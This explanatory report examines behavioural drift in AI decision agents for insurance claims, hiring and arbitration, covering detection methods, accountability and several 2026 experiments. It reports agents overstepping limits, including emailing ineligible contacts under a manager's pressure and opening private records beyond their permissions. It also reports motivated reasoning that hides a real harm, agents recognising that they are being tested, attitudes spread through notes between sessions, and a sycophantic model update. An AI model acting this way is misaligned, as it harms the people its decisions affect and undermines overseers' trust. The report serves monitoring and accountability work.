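# Behavioural drift in AI agents that make decisions: how it is detected and who answers for it

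## What drift means for an agent that makes decisions

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal a person has set. Companies and institutions now use such agents to screen job applicants, assess insurance claims and draft arbitration awards. A decision agent makes, drafts or strongly shapes decisions about people or claims, with some room for judgment. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how an agent treats the same kind of case. It can result from a new version of the underlying model, edited instructions, what has built up in the agent's memory, or the work itself.

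Organisations usually test an agent before release and then rely on it for months or years. If the agent drifts in that time, it may treat a claimant in November more strictly than it treated one with the same papers in March, and neither claimant can see the difference. Holding someone responsible requires evidence that the agent changed, that the change altered outcomes for people, and that an identifiable party was accountable for it. Most of the available evidence covers only one of these points.

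### The parts of a claims agent

In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims of less than 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven specialised agents. A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent oversees data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent looks for a matching weather event, a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary for an employee, who makes the payment decision. Allianz says a claim reaches the employee within five minutes. Nemo shows how such agents are built, but it is not a known case of drift.

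The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a more general list of parts. It covers the model, instructions, memory, planning, tools, communication protocols, controls (including human approvals) and logging. The table below groups the parts most relevant to drift, as they would appear in a claims agent like Nemo.

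| Part | Role in a claims agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the claim and the policy and reasons about them | The company that trains and serves it; the insurer or its supplier, by choosing another model |
| Instructions | Set out in ordinary language what to check and how strictly | The insurer or its supplier |
| Memory | Holds notes, earlier claims and corrections from staff | Grows with use; the insurer or its supplier can edit or clear it |
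| Tools | Fetch policy records and weather data | The tool's provider; the insurer's technical staff |
| Settings | Fix payout limits, permissions and the point at which a claim goes to a person | The insurer or its supplier |
| Human reviewer | Approves, alters or rejects the proposed decision | The insurer, through hiring, training and workload |

Memory and the human reviewer can change without anyone deciding to change them. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past. It suggests tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take, because a low override rate may mean that they are approving everything they are given. Nemo's reviewer works from a summary written by its audit agent, so a shift in how that agent summarises claims could also alter human decisions, even if the other six agents stayed the same.

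The model is the hardest part for an insurer to monitor, because its developer may replace it without changing its name. For everything else, the basic safeguard is a change log, a dated record of every change to the model, instructions, memory, tools or settings. IMDA recommends that organisations decide in advance which events should trigger a review, including model updates and modified tools.

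### Disposition, and two changes that resemble drift

How much an agent can drift depends partly on how much its instructions leave open. An agent with a detailed procedure has few choices at each stage, while one told to use its own judgment has many. The second agent's decisions depend on its disposition, meaning its stable tendency to decide or respond in a certain way. For example, one claims agent might accept a photograph of a full bin bag as proof of loss, while another asks for receipts. Drift is a change in that disposition, such as becoming more generous, even if the change improves the agent's decisions.

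Insurance regulators often define drift more narrowly. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), a bulletin from the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, defines "model drift" as a decay in performance that arises from differences between the data used in training and the data the model receives in use. This definition suits a statistical model that predicts claims from old records, because conditions change while the model stays the same. It does not fit cases where a developer replaces one language model with another.

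Machine-learning researchers have a more exact vocabulary for changes in the world. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) writes X for the features of a case and y for its correct answer, and defines concept drift as any change over time in their joint distribution, P(X, y). That distribution is the product of two factors:

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

P(X) describes which cases come in, and P(y | X) describes the right answer for a given case. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses the term "pure covariate drift" for a change in P(X) alone, and gives the example of a business whose customer base changes over time. For an insurer, P(X) changes when a cyclone season brings more complicated claims. P(y | X) changes when the insurer rewrites its policy so that a claim for a six-hour power cut, which was payable in June, is no longer payable in July.

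Neither factor describes the agent. That requires another quantity, P(D | X), where D is the agent's decision on a case. This is the disposition in mathematical form, and the agent has drifted between two dates if P(D | X) differs between them. If the policy changes but the agent's instructions do not, its decisions can become wrong even though P(D | X) stays the same. If the insurer updates the instructions, the change in P(D | X) is deliberate, and the change log should record the reason.

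AWS warns in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* that teams will fix the wrong thing if they don't distinguish between shifts in inputs, changes in the relation between inputs and outputs, and declines in output quality. For example, an insurer might rewrite its agent's instructions when a storm has only changed the claims coming in.

### Why the approval rate is a poor alarm

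Suppose an agent approves 90% of simple claims and 40% of complex ones, and 70% of incoming claims are simple. Its overall approval rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. The table shows what happens to that rate when the mix of claims changes, when the agent changes, and when both change.

| Situation | Share of simple claims | Simple claims approved | Complex claims approved | Overall approval rate |
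|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| More complex claims, same agent | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Same mix, stricter agent | 70% | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Fewer complex claims, stricter agent | 79% | 90% | 20% | about 75% |

The overall approval rate falls ten points when the agent is unchanged, but only six when the agent has halved its approvals of complex claims. A manager who investigates any drop of eight points or more would therefore look into the harmless change and miss the drift. Because of that drift, 60 people with complex cases in every thousand claims lose a payment they would have received before. In the last row, the two changes nearly cancel out in the overall rate.

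Counting simple and complex claims separately solves this version of the problem, because it makes the drop from 40% to 20% visible. But it works only if the categories capture every difference that matters. If the complex claims become harder, say because more people have lost their receipts, the agent will approve a smaller share of them even though it hasn't changed.

The insurer can avoid this difficulty by storing a fixed set of cases and giving them to the agent again at intervals, so that a changed answer cannot come from changed cases. For example, the set might contain 200 claims, 140 simple and 60 complex. At the start, the agent approves 126 of the simple claims and 24 of the complex ones, 150 in all. If only the mix of incoming claims changes, the agent will still approve about 150 of them when it is given the stored set again. If it has become stricter in the way described above,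 it will approve 138, and the twelve claims it no longer approves will all be complex ones, which staff can open and read.

Some answers will change anyway, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured this variation in two models by repeating each prompt twenty or thirty times under the same conditions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which unchanged versions of OpenAI's models gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At 7%, about four of the 60 complex claims would flip by chance, some towards approval and some away from it. A net loss of twelve approvals would stand out from that variation, but a net loss of two would not. A null test measures how much a particular agent's answers vary by chance by comparing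 the unchanged system with itself.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model that passed every stored test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next, while Sonnet 4.5 stayed stable. The paper suggests an unannounced change in infrastructure as the cause, but one failure in a small manual trial could equally be ordinary variation.

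The insurer has to run the test set on an agent with the live agent's memory, because a copy with an empty memory will not reveal drift that comes from memory. If the test uses stored weather reports instead of live ones, it will miss a fault in the weather service. The set also becomes outdated, because it lacks any kind of claim that first appeared after the insurer assembled it.

Rerunning a fixed set of cases can show that an agent's decisions changed, but judging whether they got worse requires correct answers to compare them with, and these are often missing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that the lack of reliable reference answers was cited as a barrier both by practitioners and in the published literature, along with the difficulty of setting a baseline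 and of detecting drift at all.

Commercial monitoring often uses a rolling baseline instead. AWS advises companies to update an agent's baseline weekly while the agent is still under active revision, and monthly or less often once it is stable, because a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous." This is reasonable for live traffic, where the cases change along with the agent, but a rolling baseline can miss slow drift. If the approval rate for complex claims falls by one percentage point a month, each month looks normal beside the one before, yet after twenty months the rate has fallen from 40% to 20%. With stored cases, the insurer can keep the agent's original answers and compare new ones against them indefinitely.

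Allianz's management dashboards compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes to catch deviations early, according to the company's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. This should expose an agent whose decisions differ from its reviewers', but would be much less likely to expose one whose reviewers go along with its decisions.

### The "Agent Drift" figures

The numbers people often quote for the size of drift come from a simulation. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) modelled 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring, and scored their stability with an index of twelve measures. Stable workflows completed 87.3% of their tasks and drifting ones 50.6%. The most widely quoted figure, a 42% fall, is the relative difference between these rates; the absolute difference is about 37 percentage points.

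Rath labels these results "projected". They come from a simulation whose own parameters supplied the correct answers, but they could be misread as field measurements because the list of limitations states that "our data derives from enterprise applications in financial services." The design is also partly circular. The stability index includes the rate of human intervention and the level of agreement between agents, so workflows with low scores can be expected to show more interventions and more conflicts.

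The mechanism Rath proposes is still worth testing. An agent's earlier outputs return to it through its memory and conversation history, so a small habit could reinforce itself without any change to the model. Running the same set of cases on a real agent after it has handled ten claims, and again after five hundred, would give a first indication of whether this happens.

### Where drift does most damage

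Many decisions, wide discretion and few appeals expose a field to drift. A change of only two percentage points across 100,000 decisions affects 2,000 people, although the volume also gives an analyst more data with which to find the shift. Discretion makes a changed decision hard to recognise as an error, since both the old answer and the new one can look reasonable. Where people seldom appeal, the organisation misses a signal that it has made mistakes. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not report problems when reporting is burdensome or when they do not know they can.

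Insurers already automate many decisions. In Germany, Allianz processed 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in 2025 without human involvement. The amount of discretion varies by claim. Whether a storm hit Adelaide is a question of fact, but a complex injury claim calls for judgment at many points. Claimants know when an insurer has refused them, and in its Australian system for food-spoilage claims, Allianz sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. Even so, many people will probably not contest a refusal when the sum is small.

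Hiring is more exposed because it combines all three features. Applicants who never reach an interview rarely learn how a tool ranked them, so they have little to appeal against. IMDA describes the recruitment company X0PA, whose agents score and rank candidates while people control shortlisting and final selection. X0PA trains recruiters to watch for agents that misread unusual careers. Recruiters can also override a recommendation, and the company can use their feedback to refine the system. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but it can also cause drift, since the agent could pick up recruiters' habits.

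Dispute resolution involves far fewer decisions. Arbitrators have wide discretion because they have to weigh evidence and interpret contracts, and courts review their awards only on narrow grounds. The parties usually receive reasons and can object to poor reasoning in their own case, but they cannot easily see when an argument that failed would have succeeded six months earlier.

### Who answers for a changed agent

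Five parties recur in these cases. The developer trains and serves the underlying model, and the vendor builds a decision product, often on a developer's model. The deployer is the employer, insurer or institution that uses the product to make decisions. The reviewer is the person who checks the agent's work, and the affected person is the applicant, claimant or party to the dispute. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, an insurer that builds its own claims agent is both vendor and deployer.

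A developer knows when it has updated the model but may never see a claim. The reviewer sees claims one at a time, so they would struggle to notice that approvals have halved, and the affected person sees only one decision. The deployer is usually best placed to compare decisions over time, if it keeps the records.

Accountability means having to explain a decision and correct it if it was wrong. The standard definition, from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI agent that handles insurance claims, the actor might be the insurer and the forum a regulator. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies this definition to AI systems in which several actors, such as developers and users, owe explanations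 to several forums. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds that someone must be able to trace how an output was produced, and that people who are harmed need correction and redress.

Legal liability is narrower. It is a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it needs a definite defendant. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that assigning legal responsibility requires a reliable way to trace the harmful action to a particular legal party, and that seeing what the agent did is not enough. The paper deals with agents whose owners nobody can identify. A claimant who has been refused knows who the insurer is, so the harder question is how responsibility divides between the insurer, the vendor and the developer.

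Explanation and liability do not always occur together. An insurer that discovers the 60 lost payments might reopen the files, explain that a model update changed how its agent read receipts, and pay without any finding of liability. A court might also order an insurer to pay a valid claim although nobody can reconstruct why the agent refused it. The claimant then has a remedy but no explanation, and other claimants with the same problem may never hear of it.

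Both regulators place the first duty on the deployer. IMDA holds that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents decide and do, and advises them to set out each outside supplier's obligations in a contract. In Wisconsin, an insurer's decisions must meet the same legal standards whatever tools it uses. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance suggests that insurers seek contract terms that let them audit outside suppliers and require those suppliers to cooperate with regulators. Whether an insurer can recover its losses from a vendor or developer whose update caused the refusals will depend on those contracts, and in some places on newer laws about AI systems that change after release.

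## The experiment that gave agents repetitive work

An agent's work could itself cause drift, even if nobody changes its model or instructions. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, and Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen, economists who work on AI, tested this possibility in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, with results published in February 2026. They compared the political attitudes that agents expressed after different kinds of work, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The results are evidence about whether an agent changed, but they do not show that anyone received a different decision, because the agents only summarised documents.

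The researchers told each agent that it was "Worker C" in a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They varied four conditions independently.

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Quick acceptance with specific feedback, or five to six rounds of revision in which the manager rejected adequate work without explaining why |
| Pay | Equal; unequal because of performance; unequal because of a coin flip; or skewed towards a system operated by a human |
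| Manager | Respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical |
| Stakes | No mention of consequences, or a warning that low performers might be "shut down and replaced" |

The researchers ran all 32 combinations over 3,680 sessions, or 115 sessions per combination if split evenly. This design separates the effects of the four conditions. For example, agents with a curt manager were as likely to have easy work as agents with a respectful one, so a difference between the two groups could not come from the work.

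Each agent then answered a survey on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The survey covered the legitimacy of the system, redistribution, inequality, unions, meritocracy and what companies owe their AI models. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion articles about their experience. The researchers gave them no ideological prompts.

### What repeated rejection changed

Agents that were repeatedly rejected without explanation expressed less belief in the legitimacy of the system. The average shift was about 2 to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. The shift was largest on the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". In the tweets and articles, "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the political words that most distinguished these agents from those with easy work.

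The effect looks larger in standardized terms. Cohen's d divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups. The largest effect was in Sonnet, with a d of -0.6, which the researchers describe as medium to large. A model may give very similar scores each time it answers the same survey, so a small shift can still be large compared with the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of this size means a randomly chosen agent from the repetitive condition would express less belief in the system than one from the easy condition about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the work had no effect. A manager would struggle to notice this difference in any one session, though a researcher can detect it over hundreds.

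Sonnet also became more favourable to redistribution and unions, more critical of inequality, and more inclined to agree that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. Sonnet had started as the least progressive of the three, so it could shift further in that direction. The researchers also ran the experiment three times with Sonnet and once with each of the others, so small effects were easier to detect in Sonnet.

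The work mattered, but pay and the manager's tone made little difference, which surprised the researchers. Even a pay gap decided by a coin flip had no large effect. *Overworked AI Agents Turn Marxist, Researchers Find* (2026), an article in WIRED, obscured the finding about tone by describing "unrelenting and meanspirited taskmasters".

"Repetitive work" also combines longer conversations, vaguer feedback and more rejections, and the experiment cannot show which of these caused the shift. A third group, with five or six rounds of revision and a clear explanation each time, would help to separate them. The cause would matter to an insurer whose staff send proposed decisions back to a claims agent. Staff can give reasons if unexplained rejection is the cause, or the insurer can start a new conversation for each claim if length is the cause.

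Hall, Imas and Nguyen consider their estimates conservative because the treatment was weak. An agent in use could meet thousands of rejections instead of six. But when an agent starts every case with an empty conversation, rejections can accumulate only if something carries them from one case to the next.

### How notes carried the shift forward

Many agents write down strategies and workarounds in a "skills file", which later sessions read before they start. The researchers ran a further 320 sessions to see whether attitudes could pass between sessions in the same way. Agents worked under the same conditions as before and then wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for "a future instance of yourself who will be working in a different setting". New agents read the notes and did only the easy work. On average, those with notes from the repetitive condition showed a similar shift in attitudes,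 although their own work had gone smoothly. The researchers call this result more preliminary because the follow-up was smaller.

In one note, Gemini 3 Pro advised its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to appeal, or, if there were none, to "simply execute the task as given". The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. This complicates the researchers' claim that agents use notes to transmit political orientation, because the later agents may have read a description of a bad workplace and produced the political attitudes themselves. If so, monitoring becomes harder, since a filter that searches for political opinions would miss most of the notes.

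The instruction probably encouraged this kind of note, because it called for the most important things the agent had "noticed, learned, or realized", whereas a skills file for claims would focus on how to handle them. An insurer could check its own system by letting the agent write its usual notes and then running the fixed case set with and without them.

### The role-play explanation

A language model produces text that fits what came before it. Hall hypothesized to WIRED that repeated rejection without guidance pushes the model into the persona of someone in a very unpleasant workplace. On this account, the model writes what a frustrated worker would plausibly write, without having a grievance of its own.

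Other research suggests that the politics a model expresses depend on context. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics across three countries, and found that their stated positions changed with the terminology in a question, its political premises and the user's declared ideology. Hall, Imas and Nguyen used none of these cues, but a manager who keeps rejecting good work may have a similar effect.

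A reader commenting under Imas's copy of *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* objects that the models adopted a persona rather than drifting in their preferences, because they recognised a familiar pattern, a frustrated worker under bad management, and completed it. The commenter still considers the finding about notes important, because text that passes between agents without human review is a problem whether or not the attitudes in it are real.

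The researchers accept that the agents are role-playing in a sense, but argue that the practical consequences are the same, because a persona that affects how an agent handles claims also affects the claimant, however shallow the persona is. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the attitudes are genuine, since drift concerns only what an agent decides. But it assumes that the persona affects the agent's decisions. An opinion survey encourages a model to speak as a disgruntled worker, while a claim form and a list of policy terms may encourage it to act as a careful assessor.

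The models may also have recognised that they were in a study, and the researchers found clear evidence of this in some of the agents' writing. This recognition would not explain the difference between conditions if it were equally common in all of them. But questions about unions look more like part of an experiment on labour relations when they follow half a dozen baffling rejections than when they follow a quick acceptance. A model that guessed the hypothesis could have given answers to match, as human participants sometimes do. The commenter raises a similar worry and adds that awareness of the test could also have pushed the answers the other way.

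### The missing step to decisions

Hall, Imas and Nguyen suggest that an agent's persona could matter when it approves insurance claims, shortlists applicants, drafts budgets or arbitrates commercial disputes, but they did not measure any such decisions. They planned further work on whether agents that consider a system unfair are more likely to shirk or sabotage their tasks. In December 2026, Hall announced the first projects by outside researchers that his programme had funded, including tests of AI agents at work (Hall, 2026, *Claude goes on strike, and other results from our Fall Grants program*).

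Researchers could easily test whether the shift in attitudes affects decisions by randomly assigning agents to easy or repetitive work, then giving them all the same 200 stored claims. They can't predict from the survey which way the decisions would move. An agent that doubts the fairness of institutions might side with claimants against the insurer, or it might check their evidence less carefully. If both groups approved the same claims, the shift in attitudes would matter little to a claims department.

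Several other experiments from 2026 measured agents' actions rather than their stated views. None repeated the work conditions or followed an agent for months, so they are not replications. But they show how much an agent's choices can depend on its expectations, memory and the wording of its task, all of which can change while it is in use.

### The same data under different labels

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents identical data under different labels. In the medical version, each agent received 20,000 synthetic health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. Yang described the exposure as alcohol in some runs, COVID-19 vaccination in others and an unnamed "exposure X" in the rest. In the main dataset, the exposure was harmful.

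An agent could find or miss this harm, depending on its method. An analysis that adjusted for patients' characteristics before the exposure gave an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, meaning the exposure nearly doubled the odds of cancer. The records also contained medical visits and medication from after the exposure, but adjusting for these is a mistake here. If an exposure makes people ill and ill people see doctors more often, comparing only patients with similar numbers of visits hides part of the harm.

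Yang had first asked the models to compare pairs of propositions, and all four rated alcohol a more likely cause of this cancer than vaccination. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2, consistently found harm when the label was alcohol but not when it was vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8 chose an analysis with the mistaken adjustment in 66% of its vaccination runs and 6% of its alcohol runs.

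Prior beliefs are not always a fault. In Bayesian reasoning, the odds of a conclusion after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a claims agent receives evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is fraudulent as it is if the claim is genuine. If the agent starts with a 20% probability of fraud for this type of claim, the evidence raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%. If it starts with 50%, the probability rises to 75%. The same evidence leads to different conclusions without any error in reasoning, but the insurer may never have approved either starting probability.

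Motivated reasoning is a different problem, in which the agent picks its method to suit the conclusion it expects. To look for it, Yang built a second dataset with no real harm, where the same mistaken adjustment made harm appear. An agent with a sound reason to adjust for later visits in vaccine studies would have done so in both datasets. When the mistaken analysis hid a real harm, GLM-5.2 preferred it in 72% of vaccination runs and 40% of alcohol runs. When the analysis produced a false harm, GLM-5.2 preferred it in 0% of vaccination runs and 20% of alcohol runs. Gemini showed a similar but smaller reversal. Claude Opus 4.8 tried the adjustment in many runs on the second dataset but never preferred it as its final analysis under either label, so the evidence for that model is less clear. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive.

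Clearer instructions reduced the effect. Yang first told GLM-5.2 that the question concerned the total causal effect, then added that the visits and medication came after the exposure.

| Instructions to GLM-5.2 | Found harm, alcohol label | Found harm, vaccination label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 100% | 12% | 88 points |
| With the causal question stated | 100% | 28% | 72 points |
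| With the timing of the variables stated too | 100% | 46% | 54 points |

Even with the most explicit instructions, agents missed the harm in more than half of the vaccination runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better. Its yes-or-no conclusions did not change with the label in the medical task or in a geopolitical forecast, and changed only slightly in a task about election fraud. It often applied a fixed analytical rule regardless of the intermediate results, so a model can have discretion without behaving as the others did.

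These results give an insurer reason to write down which evidence counts and how to weigh it, and then to test the agent on pairs of claims that differ only in a detail that should not matter, such as the suburb. A reviewer also needs a record of the checks the agent ran, because the agent may report only the last one in its summary. Yang's experiment does not show drift, since the agents' beliefs stayed the same throughout, but replacing the model could change those beliefs even if the instructions stayed the same.

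### One sentence of memory

Memory can alter an agent's choices even when its model stays the same. Hagar (2026) tested this in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* by having six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Every agent received the same ten search results for each question. Some also received a one-sentence memory about the user's favourite publisher or party, or a two-sentence memory about the user's distrust of mainstream media. Hagar compared each of their answers with one from the same model without the memory, over 3,000 trials.

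A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. With a right-leaning publisher, the share for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rose from 8% to 58%. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the sources to the right, while the shift for a Democrat was smaller and not statistically significant. A memory that the user distrusted the media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election raised citations of articles containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points on average. The share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited such an article rose from 24% to 54%, while the OpenAI models never cited one.

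As a placebo, Hagar also used a memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk. It had no detectable effect. Memories of the user's occupation had no significant effect either, even though college professors and real estate brokers in the United States tend to vote differently. The models therefore responded to explicit information about preferences or politics, not to the mere presence of a memory.

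An assistant that favours its user's preferred newspaper may be doing what the user wants, but similar favouritism is harder to justify in a hiring agent. If the agent's memory records that one recruiter likes candidates from large companies, two applicants with the same experience could receive different rankings depending on who is recruiting. The ranking could also shift over time as the agent stores more of the recruiter's remarks. Hagar wrote the memories and did not let the agents edit them, so the experiment does not show how often a working agent would store such a sentence. Auditors can still test an agent by removing one memory, giving it the same cases again, and seeing which decisions change.

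### Pressure and unauthorised shortcuts

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) created conditions closer to the repeated rejection in Hall, Imas and Nguyen's experiment, but measured actions. An agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset management firm had to email quarterly updates to clients. In one version, its instructions limited the recipients to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to direct marketing. Only 14 of the 415 contacts qualified. In the other, the instructions mentioned only client communications and quarterly reporting. In both, a manager sent up to six messages complaining that the agent had reached too few people, but never gave it permission to go beyond the eligible group.

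The agent contacted ineligible people in four of the fifteen runs with written limits and in thirteen of the fifteen without them. In the worst run without written limits, it reached 220 people. It searched beyond the eligible group in all thirty runs, so a check on sent emails alone would have missed eleven runs with written limits in which the agent collected ineligible contacts but did not write to them.

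Voroshilov tested the vague instructions only in combination with the manager's pressure, so the experiment cannot show whether vagueness alone would have caused the breaches. These runs all used one model, and Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI governance, scored the breaches alone. Still, the gap between four and thirteen is large, and a plausible explanation is that an agent without clear limits has to infer them, and a manager's complaints can influence what it infers.

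The firm had the same legal duties in both versions, regardless of what its instructions left out. Using personal data for direct marketing without consent is an offence in Hong Kong. Each email looked correct on its own, but the simulated firm kept no record of the agent's searches, so it could not have explained to a regulator how the agent had chosen the recipients. Voroshilov then added four controls: a statement of purpose in every turn, a search tool that returned only eligible contacts, a log, and a check before each email. With all four in place, the agent contacted no ineligible people.

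Records of earlier work may also cause drift in an agent that otherwise resists pressure. *Inherited goal drift* (Menon et al., 2026), cited by Voroshilov, found that current models resisted adversarial pressure but drifted from their goals after receiving records of work by weaker agents. This resembles the finding about notes, except that these agents departed from an assigned goal rather than just expressing a different opinion.

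Agents also exceed their permissions when nobody pressures them. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to draft a follow-up email. The contact record it already has is enough, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox. They tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. The most capable models crossed a boundary in 43 to 61% of runs, usually by collecting more data than the task required. The shortcuts were mostly unnecessary, since at least one run succeeded without a violation on 86% of the tasks.

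These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if trial agents took a shortcut in at least two of eight attempts. They describe the benchmark as a stress test. Each model's rate stayed nearly the same when they repeated the runs. They use "drift" in their title to mean an agent going beyond its permissions within one task. An agent can have a stable tendency to do this, so its behaviour need not change from month to month.

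When a decision involves discretion, the danger is that an agent relies on information it should never have opened. A claims agent might find an old dispute in a claimant's file and treat the new claim as more suspect, even though the dispute is irrelevant under the policy. Blocking the agent's access to such files is safer than instructing it not to open them. But some restrictions make an agent less useful. When Cao and colleagues had one model plan its steps before carrying them out, its rate of violations fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate in runs without violations fell from 94% to 23%. An insurer that adds such a control should also count how many claims the agent still completes correctly.

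## Models that changed behind an unchanged name

Rejection, notes and memories can change how an agent behaves while its model stays the same, but the model itself can also change. A claims agent usually reaches its model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's, and every request includes the model's name. The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model, decides which model that name refers to. Either can switch the name to a different model while the insurer's instructions, memory and settings stay the same.

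### What a model name guarantees

Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. OpenAI's chat-latest, for example, points to a model currently in use in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to it on 24 June 2026, and further updates followed on 7 October and 24 November. With the November update, OpenAI told developers that the underlying model would keep changing regularly and recommended its GPT-6.2 models for live products.

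Other names point to a snapshot, a stored version that the developer does not alter. Anthropic promises that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change. The undated name claude-sonnet-4-5 instead points to the most recent dated version of that model. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moves such names to a new version within a week of its release. From the 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic treats undated names as fixed, so claude-sonnet-4-6 does not move even though it looks like the older name.

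Even when a model snapshot is fixed, the infrastructure that runs it can change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that worsened Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A provider can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Such edits caused three incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

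Snapshots also expire. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 on 1 April 2027, less than seventeen months after the date in its name. An insurer that chooses a dated version only postpones the change, but it knows the deadline and has time to run its fixed case set on the old and new models side by side. An insurer that buys a finished product would have to ask the vendor which model name the product uses.

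### The 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a paper that went viral that year, compared the March and June snapshots of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Developers could request a snapshot by its date, but the plain name gpt-4 pointed to the latest version, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. Anyone who used the plain name would have moved from one version to the next without changing their own software.

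| GPT-4's results in the revised paper | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that passed once extra text was removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answered questions from opinion polls | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

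*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) argued that the first version of the paper had shown a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers had inferred. A model acquires most of its abilities in its long initial training, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning affects how it uses them. The June version of GPT-4 had begun putting formatting marks around its code, probably so that it would display neatly in a chat window, which made the testing software reject the whole answer. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, the June version did better than the March one.

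The essay's second objection was that the first version of the paper had tested 500 numbers, all of them prime. In the essay's own test of 500 composite numbers, GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. On a set that contains only primes, that switch looks like a collapse in mathematical skill. Chen and colleagues then used 500 numbers of each kind, and the March version still did much better. A difference in the composite numbers helps reconcile the two results, because the essay excluded those with factors below 30 and the revised paper did not. A model can tell from the last digit that 16,450 is composite, so easy numbers may account for part of the March version's lead.

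The difference between behaviour and ability matters little to a claimant. If an insurer's software cannot read an approval because the model has added formatting marks, the claimant still does not get paid. The insurer has more reason to care about the difference, because it might fix the problem with one line of code instead of a new model.

On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of these changes were probably ordinary variation between runs of the same version, which the paper did not measure for the exam. It did measure this for the opinion questions, where 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the two versions, compared with at most 7% when the researchers ran the same version twice. An insurer that tracked only its agent's accuracy could miss a change of this kind, even though many claimants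 would get a different answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the difference to be subtle. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

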